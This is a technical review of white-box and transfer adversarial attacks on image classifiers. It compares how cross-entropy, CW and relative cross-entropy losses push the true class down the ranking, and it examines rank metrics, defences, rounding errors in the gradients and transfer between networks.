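FDA beats CE in the earlier study, with a mean rank of 380 to 247, but loses to it in the later one, 499 to 604. A mean rank therefore applies only to an attack with particular settings on a particular network, and a paper that compares its new attack with five-step PGD may be using a weak baseline.

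The CW figures are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report an ICR of 391 for CW in their main comparison and 390 in two other places, but 56 in an experiment that varies the temperature, a scaling factor inside the CE loss. The CE and RCE figures in that experiment match those elsewhere, and the paper doesn't explain why the CW figure differs. On another network, DenseNet-121, CW reaches 637 and CE 852. The ratio of CE to CW could be anything from 1.3 to 14.

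One possible cause is a cutoff in the loss, like the margin κ in the original CW attack. *FDA* gives a formula with a cutoff at zero, while the formula of Zhang and colleagues has none. If some of the code applied one, the attack would stop as soon as the prediction changed, which would fit averages as low as 22 and 56. This is a guess, but running both versions of the loss on the same images would be an easy test.

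The OLNR figures in *FDA* cover only fooled images, but including the other images would change them little on ResNet-152. The mean rank of the old label would be 79 instead of 90 for the least-likely attack and 371 instead of 380 for FDA.

The problem matters more when attacks often fail. *FDA* includes a network defended by adversarial logit pairing, which trains it to produce similar logits for the clean and attacked copies of an image. At a budget of 8, FDA has an OLNR of 81.7 and a fooling rate of 80.0%, while PGD with CE has 77.6 and 85.0%. Averaged over all images, the values are 65.6 for FDA and 66.1 for PGD, so FDA's small lead disappears. At a budget of 16, PGD leads even on the published OLNR, by 302 to 241.

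### Attacks that stop at the boundary

In 2020, Mopuri and colleagues compared seven attacks that differ in more than their loss. They included FGSM, PGD, I-FGSM aimed at the least likely class, DeepFool and CW, as well as two universal attacks, which add one fixed perturbation to every image. The tests covered 10,000 correctly classified images and four networks (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). The areas under the FR@K curve, up to K = 100, were:

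| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM, least likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Universal | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal, computed without images | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool and CW (same area for both) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An attack can have a small area because it often fails, or because it succeeds but leaves the old label near the top. The second reason applies to CW and DeepFool, since Mopuri and colleagues describe both attacks' fooling rates as very high. DeepFool never pushed the old label below third place. The areas for FGSM are harder to interpret because they reflect both reasons.

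DeepFool and CW have low ranks because they are designed to minimize the perturbation, so they don't push the input far past the decision boundary. The other five attacks aren't designed to use less than their budget of 10. Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool and CW aren't held to the same limit. They also found that raising CW's learning rate increased its FR@K score but made the perturbations larger and more visible. CW's area of 0.02 therefore reflects the chosen settings rather than a limit of the method.

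This objection applies less to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, where "CW" is only a loss and every attack had the same budget and number of steps. Unless a cutoff affected the result, CW fell behind CE because it pushed the image in a different direction.

The dispute is partly about what "strong" means. *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) calls an attack strong if it produces a large difference between the correct predictions and the predictions under attack. Another common view is that the stronger attack succeeds with a smaller perturbation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark in *AttackBench* on this second view. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

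For every image, the benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds. The smallest one found by any attack serves as the reference. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD take part by searching for the lowest budget at which they succeed. If M is the smallest budget at which the reference perturbations fool the network on every image, the score for one network works out as

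optimality = (M − mean size found by the attack) / (M − mean reference size)

The means cover the correctly classified images, and any size above M counts as M. Suppose the reference sizes for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds sizes of 1, 3 and 3. Then M is 3, the reference mean is 2, and the attack's mean is 2.33, so the optimality is (3 − 2.33)/(3 − 2), or 67%.

Class rank may be an unfair measure of DeepFool, which aims for small perturbations, but DeepFool also does badly when judged by perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ norm, it fooled the networks on 98.3% of images but had an optimality of only 46.8%, compared with 93.2% for PGD and 62.9% for FGSM. Its perturbations are small, but other methods find smaller ones. It does need much less computation than PGD, with about 130 forward passes per image against 1,000.

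The best loss can depend on whether attacks are judged by class rank or by the size of the perturbation they need. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, Cinà and colleagues tested two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The one that used a rescaled difference of logits, a relative of the CW loss, scored 97.0%, while the one that used cross-entropy scored 39.1%. Other details of the code may have contributed to the gap. Still, the kind of loss that looks weak in the rank experiments may be the better choice for finding small perturbations. None of these studies tests this directly by measuring both ranks and smallest perturbations for the same attacks.

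Low-rank attacks can also be harder to detect. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The detector works well against FGSM, PGD and I-FGSM but less well against CW and DeepFool. The perturbations of the first three look like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive, while those of CW and DeepFool tend to follow the edges in the image.

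### Does rank predict other damage?

Rank would be more useful if it also predicted what happens after the attack, for example when someone edits the image or uses the network for another task. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of edits by doubling the brightness of attacked images, doubling their contrast, or adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and then measuring the ICR again.

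| Loss | No change | Brightness | Contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 390 | 216 | 185 | 33 |
| CE | 753 | 489 | 460 | 71 |
| RCE | 1,000 | 898 | 877 | 201 |

The three losses stay in the same order after every edit. Noise weakens the attacks most, and RCE keeps a fifth of its original rank while CE and CW keep less than a tenth. This is only limited support for ICR as a measure of how well an attack withstands editing, because the outcome is also measured by ICR. The results don't show how often the network returned to the correct answer.

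*FDA* includes a more independent test, although it isn't presented as a test of rank. The paper reports fooling rates on Inception-ResNet v2 behind eight defences that alter the image before classification, such as blurring, JPEG compression and random resizing. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for the undefended network at a budget of 4, and the last three are for defended networks at a budget of 16. Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches.

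| Attack | OLNR | NLOR | Fooling rate, undefended | JPEG | Random resizing | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 488 | 493 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| PGD with CE | 314 | 75 | 94.2% | 79.8% | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| PGD, least likely class | 67 | 314 | 74.3% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 30.8% |
| PGD with CW | 44 | 45 | 94.6% | 31.8% | 42.9% | 24.1% |

OLNR puts the four attacks in the same order as their fooling rates against all eight defences. The undefended fooling rate does not, because it places CW second, while CW comes last against every defence. NLOR also gives a different order, because it places the least-likely attack above CE.

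A plausible explanation is that an attack that pushes the old label far down has usually moved the image well past the boundary, so the answer stays wrong even after a defence removes part of the perturbation. If the old label is still in second place, the image is usually closer to the boundary, and the defence is more likely to restore that label. The evidence covers only four attacks on one network, at two different budgets, but it is the best evidence in these studies that the old label's rank provides information that the success rate does not.

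The captioning test in *FDA* uses Show-and-Tell, a program that writes captions for photos. Show-and-Tell builds on an Inception v3 network that was first trained on ImageNet and then trained further for captioning. The attacker had access only to the original ImageNet network and used it to compute the perturbations. *FDA* scores the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

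Without an attack, the score was 103.2. It fell to 47.9 under PGD with CE, to 47.1 under the least-likely version, and to 4.9 under FDA. Pure noise scored 2.8, so FDA left the program almost nothing in the picture to describe. When the attacker also had access to the captioning network, PGD with CE lowered the score to 31.7 and FDA lowered it to 4.1. An earlier attack designed for captioning lowered it to 10.8.

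Class rank doesn't explain these results well. On Inception v3, at a smaller budget, the two PGD versions had OLNRs of 525 and 92 and NLORs of 62 and 599, yet they damaged the captions almost equally. The cosine distance between clean and attacked features in the layer just before the logits fits better, at 0.51 for CE and 0.49 for the least-likely version. But FDA's distance was only slightly higher, at 0.55, even though its captions scored a tenth as much.

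The captioning test therefore supports measuring the network's features more than measuring class ranks, and it supports the cosine only weakly. The captioning program never uses the list of classes, so it makes sense that an attack on the features hurts it most. FDA is also the only one of the three attacks that scores high on both OLNR and NLOR, and a comparison of three attacks can't rule out that this combination matters.

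### When the true class always comes last

RCE puts the true class last on nearly every image, so anyone who knows about the attack can recover the correct answer at least 99.5% of the time by picking the lowest-ranked class. Because the network misclassifies some of these images even without an attack, this method could be more accurate than the network is on clean images.

This trick only works for someone who knows which images have been attacked and how, because on a clean image the class in last place is almost never the right one. Still, an attack with the best possible ICR doesn't necessarily hide the true class best. An attacker who wants to hide it from someone with the whole list would do better to leave it at an unpredictable rank, even though a random order has a mean ICR of only about 500.

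The logits can reveal the true class even when it isn't ranked last. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, which reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict the original label from the 1,000 logits alone. It was correct in 75.4% of cases, compared with 41.9% for a single-layer version, so the pattern in the logits was more complex than one class ranking last. Li and colleagues found that attacks leave traces on a few fixed classes, whatever wrong label they produce.

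A newer defence exploits a similar weakness in CLIP. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) flips and rotates each image to make five altered copies, and measures how CLIP's internal representation of the image differs from those of the copies. For attacked images, the differences tend to point the same way, and the defence uses their average direction to move the representation back towards the original meaning. Across 13 datasets, a ten-step PGD attack cut CLIP's average accuracy to 0.1%, and the defence raised it to 80.9%, but the defended model's accuracy on clean images was only 60.2%.

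Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a sign that the attack reveals the label. Su and Balogh argue that untargeted PGD moves the image directly away from the true class, so the perturbation contains information about where that class was. To test this, they stopped PGD as soon as the answer changed. Against undefended CLIP, the full and shortened attacks were equally successful, both reducing accuracy to 0.03% on six datasets. Against the defended model, accuracy fell from 81.4% under full PGD to 54.1% under the shortened version. Targeted PGD, which doesn't use the true label, reduced it further, to 35.4%.

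These results go against the pattern in the defences that *FDA* tested, so whether a full PGD run is stronger than one that stops at the boundary depends on the defence. Blurring or compressing an image weakens the perturbation, so an attack that goes far past the boundary has an advantage. Su and Balogh's defence looks for the direction of the attack and reverses it, so going further makes the attack easier to undo. Su and Balogh don't report class ranks, but a run that stops at the boundary would normally leave the true class higher in the list than a full run.

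Attackers can also adapt. When Su and Balogh gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, the best attack reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2% on six datasets. An attacker who expected someone to look for the true class at the bottom of the ranking could similarly stop before it reached last place.

### White-box studies since 2025

Recent white-box papers still mostly report top-1 results. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) includes a vision transformer, a newer type of network than those in the rank studies, and reports accuracy after the attack and the number of altered pixel values.

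*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* uses rank to choose among candidate images, not to score the attack. It generates new pictures of the same object rather than adding a small perturbation. For each target class, it produces ten candidates and keeps the one in which the target ranks highest. It counts a white-box attack as successful only if the target ranks first. This happened in 97.8% of cases on ResNet-50, compared with 84.2% for the best earlier method tested.

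*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports top-1 and top-5 success rates on vision transformers for attacks that place a written word on the image. In one setting, the rates were 46.5% for top-1 and 75.3% for top-5. These attacks aren't limited to small perturbations, so their success rates can't be compared with the ranks from PGD. Most published white-box OLNR and ICR values still come from the 2019 to 2022 studies, which used ResNet, Inception and similar networks.

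## Why different loss functions leave the true class at different ranks

When Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using the same procedure and budget for each loss, CW left the true class at a mean rank of 391, CE at 753 and RCE at 1,000. All three losses push the true class down, but they differ in which wrong classes they push up, as their gradients show.

### From the loss to the pixels

Each I-FGSM step follows the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this gradient is a weighted sum over the K classes:

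∇ₓL = w₁∇ₓz₁ + … + w_K∇ₓz_K, where wᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and ∇ₓzᵢ is the pixel change that raises it fastest. These pixel changes depend only on the network and the image, so the loss affects the step only through the weights wᵢ. The step pushes a class's logit up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the step, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

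To write the weights compactly, let P be the list of softmax probabilities p₁ to p_K, and let Y_c be a list with 1 for class c and 0 elsewhere. Here gt is the true class, j is the wrong class with the highest logit, and LL is the least likely class.

The cross-entropy of the true class is

CE = −log p_gt = −z_gt + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The first term contributes −1 to the weight of the true class. The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is pᵢ. The weights are therefore P − Y_gt. The least-likely attack maximises log p_LL, so its weights are Y_LL − P. The CW loss is z_j − z_gt, so its weights are Y_j − Y_gt.

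RCE starts from CE and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes, treating each class in turn as if it were the true one:

RCE = CE_gt − (CE₁ + … + CE_K) / K

Each CE_k has weights P − Y_k, and their average is P − 1/K. Subtracting this average from P − Y_gt cancels P and leaves 1/K − Y_gt. RCE is the only one of the four losses whose weights do not depend on the current logits.

### Three classes

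Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the three-class example from the start of the report, where the true class A has a logit of 1, B has 0.2 and C has −1.2. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, which give these weights:

| Loss | A (true) | B | C | Class it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 | B |
| CW | −1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| CE, least likely class | −0.64 | −0.29 | 0.93 | C |
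| RCE | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | B and C equally |

The overall scale doesn't matter, so we can rescale the first, second and fourth rows to give A a weight of −1, which makes them easier to compare. CW then puts all the positive weight on B. CE puts about 80% of it on B and about 20% on C, in proportion to their probabilities, and RCE splits it equally between them. Unlike these three, the least-likely loss lowers B as well as A.

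Suppose an attack could move the logits directly, in a straight line. CW would bring A level with B after a distance of 0.57 and with C after 3.11, while RCE would do so after 0.65 and 1.80. RCE therefore needs about 15% more distance to change the predicted class, but about 40% less to put the true class last. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' description of CE and CW as prioritising how quickly they fool the network.

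### RCE without the softmax

The formula for RCE can be simplified further. Every CE_k equals −z_k + log S, where S is the sum of the exponentials. With z̄ for the mean logit,

RCE = (−z_gt + log S) − (−z̄ + log S) = z̄ − z_gt

The softmax cancels out, so RCE equals the mean logit, z̄, minus the true class's logit. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the logits sum to almost exactly zero for every image, so z̄ stays close to zero however the pixels change. Maximizing RCE in these networks therefore only lowers the true class's logit.

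Zhao, Liu and Larson published the targeted counterpart in 2021, in *On Success and Simplicity*. Their logit loss raises the target class's logit, z_t, without using the softmax. A targeted RCE raises z_t − z̄, which is the same when z̄ is zero. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks using the two losses transfer about equally well to other networks, as expected from the algebra. The logit loss is still a standard method, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists it among the simple gradient methods for targeted attacks.

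The two papers explain their losses differently. *On Success and Simplicity* bases its explanation on the size of the gradient. For a targeted attack, the derivative of CE with respect to z_t is −1 + p_t, which shrinks to zero as the target's probability p_t approaches 1, while the derivative of the logit loss is always −1. But a sign step uses only the gradient's sign, and the momentum method the paper uses divides each new gradient by its length, so in exact arithmetic a shrinking gradient could not slow such an attack.

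The direction of the gradient is a better explanation. Once the target ranks first, CE concentrates on lowering the logits of its strongest rivals, while the logit loss only raises the target's logit. *On Success and Simplicity* found that CW did consistently worse than the logit loss in its tests, and similarly suggests that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and may limit how high the target's logit rises.

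### Why the logits add up to zero

The simplification of RCE depends on the sum being zero. Zhang and colleagues found that this property held despite large changes to the random initial weights, and also in CIFAR-10 networks trained on unbalanced data, with 5,000 images in the largest class and 500 in the smallest.

They admit that they "do not have a clear explanation", but offer part of one. The probabilities in P add up to 1, and so do the entries of Y_gt, so the CE weights P − Y_gt always add up to zero. To test whether this matters, they trained networks with the weights wP − Y_gt. The sum of the logits kept falling with w = 1.1 and kept rising with w = 0.9, and training failed to converge in both cases. They conclude that w = 1 is necessary for the logits to sum to zero, but probably not sufficient.

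*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020), which is about training in general and doesn't discuss attacks, probably describes the missing condition. A network's last layer computes each logit by multiplying the image's features by that class's weights and adding the results. Adding the same number to every class's weight for one feature would shift all the logits equally and leave the softmax output unchanged. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on the sum of those weights, and its gradient cannot change that sum.

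Weight decay can. This common training technique shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so the sum shrinks too:

sum at time t = exp(−λt) × sum at the start

where λ is the strength of the decay. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and the measured sums closely followed this curve. Once every feature's weights add up to zero across the classes, and the constant terms do too, the logits must add up to zero for any image, attacked or not. The starting weights then stop mattering, as Zhang and colleagues observed. The explanation also makes a prediction that neither paper tests. A network trained without weight decay should keep the sums it started with, and its logits need not add up to zero.

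### Temperature connects the losses

The division of the upward push can also be changed gradually. A temperature T divides all logits before the softmax, and the weights of CE become

(1/T) × (P_T − Y_gt)

where P_T is the list of probabilities at that temperature. For two wrong classes x and y, the ratio of their weights is exp((z_x − z_y)/T). In the three-class example, B receives 80% of the push at T = 1 and 54% at T = 8. As T grows, the ratio approaches 1 and CE turns into RCE. As T approaches zero, the strongest wrong class receives everything and CE turns into CW.

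Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50:

| Temperature | 1/100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ICR | 77 | 347 | 394 | 492 | 753 | 947 | 988 | 999.6 |

The upper half of the range fits the theory well. Changing one constant in ordinary cross-entropy is enough to match RCE almost exactly.

The lower half is harder to interpret because the paper reports an ICR of 56 for CW in this experiment and about 391 elsewhere. If 56 is correct, CE is still approaching CW at T = 1/100. But if the correct value is 391, CE had already reached CW's level at T = 1/4, and something else must explain the drop to 77.

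Rounding errors may be one reason different loss functions leave the true class at different ranks. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) examines how standard software computes cross-entropy gradients. The margin is the true class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's weight in the gradient rounds to zero once the margin passes about 16.6, and the other classes' weights round to zero near 88. A temperature of 1/100 multiplies every logit by 100, so these limits correspond to original margins of about 0.17 and 0.88.

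The highest logit on a clean image averages about 17 for ResNet-50, so many images probably start above both limits, where their gradient would be zero. I-FGSM starts from the clean image, so it would leave these images unchanged, and those classified correctly would keep their true class in first place. If this happened to four-fifths of the images and the rest ended at rank 391, the mean would be 79, close to the reported 77. This explanation is a guess, but the ASR@1 at this temperature, which the paper doesn't report, would show whether it is right.

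### When rounding decides the comparison

Rounding can also distort comparisons at the normal temperature. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this error by dividing the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiplying them by a factor recomputed at every step. This in effect adapts the temperature to each image.

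They compared the losses on 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 attack steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Rescaled CE lowered accuracy more than plain CE on all 15 networks and more than CW on 14. CW lowered it more than plain CE on 12, so by top-1 accuracy CW was usually the stronger of those two, the reverse of their order by ICR on ResNet-50. In one extreme case, a network kept 79.1% accuracy under plain CE but only 40.1% under CW.

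A similar gap appears in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025), which trained networks at different temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 50 kept 93.0% accuracy under PGD with CE, compared with 0% for one trained at the usual temperature. Under CW, the figures were 36.1% and 19.2%.

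Xuan and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of greater robustness. The CW figures show an improvement, but the 57-point difference between the two attacks suggests that PGD often had no usable gradient. Training at a high temperature encourages large logits, because they are divided by the temperature before the loss is computed. At a temperature of 1, the margins may then be wide enough to trigger the rounding problem.

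These results are a reason to check the success rate before interpreting a rank. On the undefended ResNet-50, CE, CW and RCE all had an ASR@1 of 100%, so the differences in their mean ranks at T = 1 cannot come from images stuck at the start.

### Logits move together

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can change only pixels, but argue that the best direction for the logits should still give a nearly optimal change to the image. Their measurements show that this connection is loose.

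If RCE could follow its logit gradient exactly on 1,000 classes, the true class would account for 99.9% of the squared distance the logits move. On ResNet-50, its actual share is only about 4%, as estimated from the reported averages for the drop in its logit (from about 17 to −5.9), the spread of the logits, and their cosine similarity (−0.21). The rest comes from the logits of other classes, which move because the classes share features inside the network.

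*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows the same effect for targeted attacks. For 50 attacked images on ResNet-50, the logit loss kept raising the target's logit, but over many steps it also considerably raised the logits of other classes.

Shared features may explain why the true class stops at a middling rank under CW. In logit space, CW lowers the true class at every step, as RCE does, and with enough steps it would also put that class last. But the class it raises is usually similar to the true one. For example, many of the features that support "water buffalo" also support "ox", so when CW tries to raise the first and lower the second, the two parts of its loss work against each other. RCE has no such conflict, since lowering "ox" can lower "water buffalo" along with it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the experiments described here measured these interactions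 class by class.

The final logits fit the broader claim that RCE spreads its effect across classes. After the attack, the highest logit on ResNet-50 averages 10.3 under RCE, compared with 14.6 under CW and 16.9 under CE, so the wrong answer is less dominant under RCE. RCE also doesn't push the true class to an unusually low logit, since the lowest logit on a clean image already averages −5.8.

Spreading the push makes RCE trail CE in the early iterations, especially on ASR@1, both on ResNet-50 and when the images transfer to DenseNet-121. In the idealised logit space with 1,000 classes, RCE must travel about 41% further than CW to reach the nearest boundary. By step 20 on ResNet-50, CE, CW and RCE had all reached an ASR@1 of 100%, but an attacker limited to a few steps would have reason to prefer CE.

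### Is RCE fitted to the metric?

The same paper introduced both RCE and the ICR. RCE lowers the true class's logit and the ICR measures that logit's rank, so RCE can be expected to score high on it. Zhang and colleagues reply that the attack never uses k during optimisation, that gradients can't maximise the ICR directly because it is discrete, and that RCE also improves the other existing metrics.

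The first two points are true but don't answer the objection. A loss can favour a metric without containing it, and −z_gt is about as close to a smooth version of the ICR as a loss can be. The match isn't perfect, since in the three-class example the shortest route to last place lowers A and raises only C, covering a distance of 1.56 against 1.80 for RCE. But with 1,000 classes, the shortest route consists mostly of lowering the true class.

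Some other metrics provide stronger evidence. OLNR adds little, because it equals the ICR whenever the network classified the clean image correctly. ASR@1 was already 100% for CE and CW, so RCE could not improve on it. NRT distance is more informative. Moving the true class from first to last while keeping the others in order would shift ranks by only about 2 places on average, but RCE's NRT distance is 81 higher than CE's. The same move would lower the cosine similarity only from 1 to about 0.96, while RCE reaches −0.21. RCE therefore changes the whole output more than CE does, which the ICR does not measure.

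The exception is NLOR, where the least-likely attack scores 889 and RCE scores 571. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of RCE that raises the least likely class, which reached an NLOR of 996 but an ICR of 687, below that of ordinary CE. Its NRT distance and cosine similarity were almost the same as those of standard RCE. So two attacks that change the output by about the same amount can each score higher on the metric that tracks the class they move.

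The charge therefore holds for the ICR, where RCE's advantage is largely built in, but not for the measures of the whole output. Neither kind of measure shows that the larger change helps an attacker. Showing this would take a test whose outcome doesn't depend on the order of the logits, such as the captioning experiment in *FDA*. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test with RCE.

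## Transfer experiments: what rank shows on models the attacker cannot see

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues also measured class ranks in transfer attacks. The losses that pushed the true class furthest down the ranking on the surrogate also did so on other networks, though ASR@1 often showed almost no difference between losses. They took this as evidence against the common belief that strong white-box attacks transfer badly, but their experiments settle only part of that dispute.

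### Why strong attacks seemed to transfer badly

The belief that stronger attacks transfer less well comes from comparing FGSM, which takes one step, with I-FGSM, which takes several. I-FGSM fools the surrogate far more often, but Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 that its adversarial examples fooled other models less often than FGSM's did. They suggested that this inverse relationship might hold for attack methods in general.

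*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share. The paper ran I-FGSM on Inception v3 at a budget of 16, with one to ten steps. Success on the other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose. Success stayed high with MI-FGSM, a version that adds momentum by carrying part of the earlier gradients into each new step.

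*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark, shows the same pattern. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the success rates were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |

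The last row already rules out a simple trade-off, since MI-FGSM is the strongest of the three on the surrogate and also transfers best.

FGSM and I-FGSM also differ in how far they move the image. Researchers usually set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, and the benchmark's ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, the full budget. A pixel value therefore reaches the limit only if all ten steps push it the same way. If seven steps push it up and three push it down, it ends 6.4 from where it started, while FGSM moves it by the full 16. Under this rule, adding steps also makes each one smaller, so a test that varies the number of steps can't separate the two effects.

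### Separating step size from the number of steps

Zhang and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps separately, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. At a fixed step size, ASR@1 on the other networks rose with the number of steps, then levelled off. At a fixed number of steps, it rose with the step size. With enough steps, I-FGSM outperformed FGSM. They concluded that I-FGSM as usually run transfers badly because it takes too few steps rather than too many.

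The ICR followed the same trend but stayed low. After 20 steps of 1/255, the true class had a mean rank of about 15 out of 1,000 on the target models. With steps of 4/255, the mean rank was about 40, far from the 500.5 expected from a random order.

The perturbation's L2 norm may explain much of this. Two attacks with the same L∞ limit can have very different L2 norms, because one changes more pixels by the full amount. Zhang and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between I-FGSM's transfer rate and its L2 norm. They argue that the norm can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM would then never beat FGSM. The argument is sound, since FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget and so has about the largest L2 norm that the budget allows.

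Within the I-FGSM runs, however, the number of steps, the norm and the strength on the surrogate all increase together, so the experiment can't show which of them improves transfer. Comparing perturbations of equal L2 norm would help, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

Later studies report that more steps can reduce transfer. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that I-FGSM transferred worse as the number of steps grew, and that momentum only partly prevented this. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) treats such a drop as a typical sign of overfitting. It proposes shrinking the steps as the attack proceeds, which keeps the success rate stable wherever the attacker stops.

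*StyleAT* (2026) tested DiffPrivate, an attack on face recognition that normally stops once it has fooled the surrogate. The study switched off this early stopping and divided the success rate on other models by the rate on the surrogate. Both this ratio and the success rate on the surrogate were highest at 70 steps. Success on the other models is the product of the two, so it must have peaked there too.

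A third result falls in between. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attacks on six commercial models that handle both images and text, with 100 image pairs per model. Mean success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. The difference between 300 and 500 steps is six pairs out of 600, so success seems to level off rather than decline.

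*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) offers a reason for the disagreement. It found that transfer depends much more than expected on the number of steps, the step size and the momentum, which researchers often overlook when they compare attacks. These settings also affect attacks differently. VMI-FGSM, which smooths out variation between neighbouring gradients, kept improving as the number of steps increased.

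### Equal success rates, different ranks

All these later results are success rates, so they don't test whether rank transfers. The best evidence for that comes from another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which fixed the attack at 20 steps of 4/255 and changed only the loss. They ran it with plain I-FGSM and with a stronger attack, MI-DI-TI-FGSM, which adds three techniques:

- Momentum (MI) carries earlier gradients forward.
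- Diverse inputs (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient.
- Translation invariance (TI) smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works if the picture shifts slightly.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results on three of the five target models were:

| Attack and loss | DenseNet-121: ASR@1 | ICR | ResNet-152: ASR@1 | ICR | Inception v3: ASR@1 | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
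| I-FGSM, CW | 76.5% | 15 | 85.6% | 24 | 34.6% | 5 |
| I-FGSM, CE | 75.4% | 34 | 85.2% | 61 | 34.8% | 8 |
| I-FGSM, RCE | 75.8% | 72 | 85.6% | 145 | 36.8% | 13 |
| MI-DI-TI, CW | 98.1% | 78 | 98.2% | 82 | 76.8% | 39 |
| MI-DI-TI, CE | 99.3% | 221 | 99.4% | 249 | 82.4% | 90 |
| MI-DI-TI, RCE | 99.2% | 483 | 99.0% | 518 | 83.0% | 142 |

On DenseNet-121, CE and RCE differ by 0.4 points in ASR@1 under plain I-FGSM and by 0.1 points under MI-DI-TI. With 1,000 images, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. But the mean ICR is more than twice as high with RCE in both cases.

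Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. With two surrogates, five targets for each and two attacks, there are 20 comparisons. RCE has the highest ICR and CW the lowest in all 20. By ASR@1, RCE beats CE in 11, loses in eight and ties in one. So the choice between CE and RCE has a consistent effect on the true class's rank but almost none on how often the attack succeeds.

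If the classes were ranked in random order, the true class would have a mean rank of 500.5. Under plain I-FGSM, its mean rank is 34 with CE and 72 with RCE, which is still close to the top. These means are low partly because the attack fails on about a quarter of the images, where the true class stays at rank 1. On the fooled images alone, the means are about 45 for CE and 95 for RCE.

On DenseNet-121, MI-DI-TI with RCE reaches a mean ICR of 483 and an ASR@1 of 99.2%, close to the 500.5 and 99.9% for a random order. On average, the true class ranks about as high as any other class. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, the same attack puts the true class last on nearly every image. So the attack may be suppressing the true class on ResNet-50 but only removing the evidence for it on DenseNet-121.

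The mean alone isn't enough to confirm this, since a mean of 483 is compatible with an ASR@500 anywhere from zero to 96%. Zhang and colleagues also plotted ASR@k for a range of k, and RCE's advantage was clearest at large k.

### When rank on the surrogate is a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that top-k attack strength is transferable. Their tables support this for the same attack run with different losses, but not for comparisons between different attacks.

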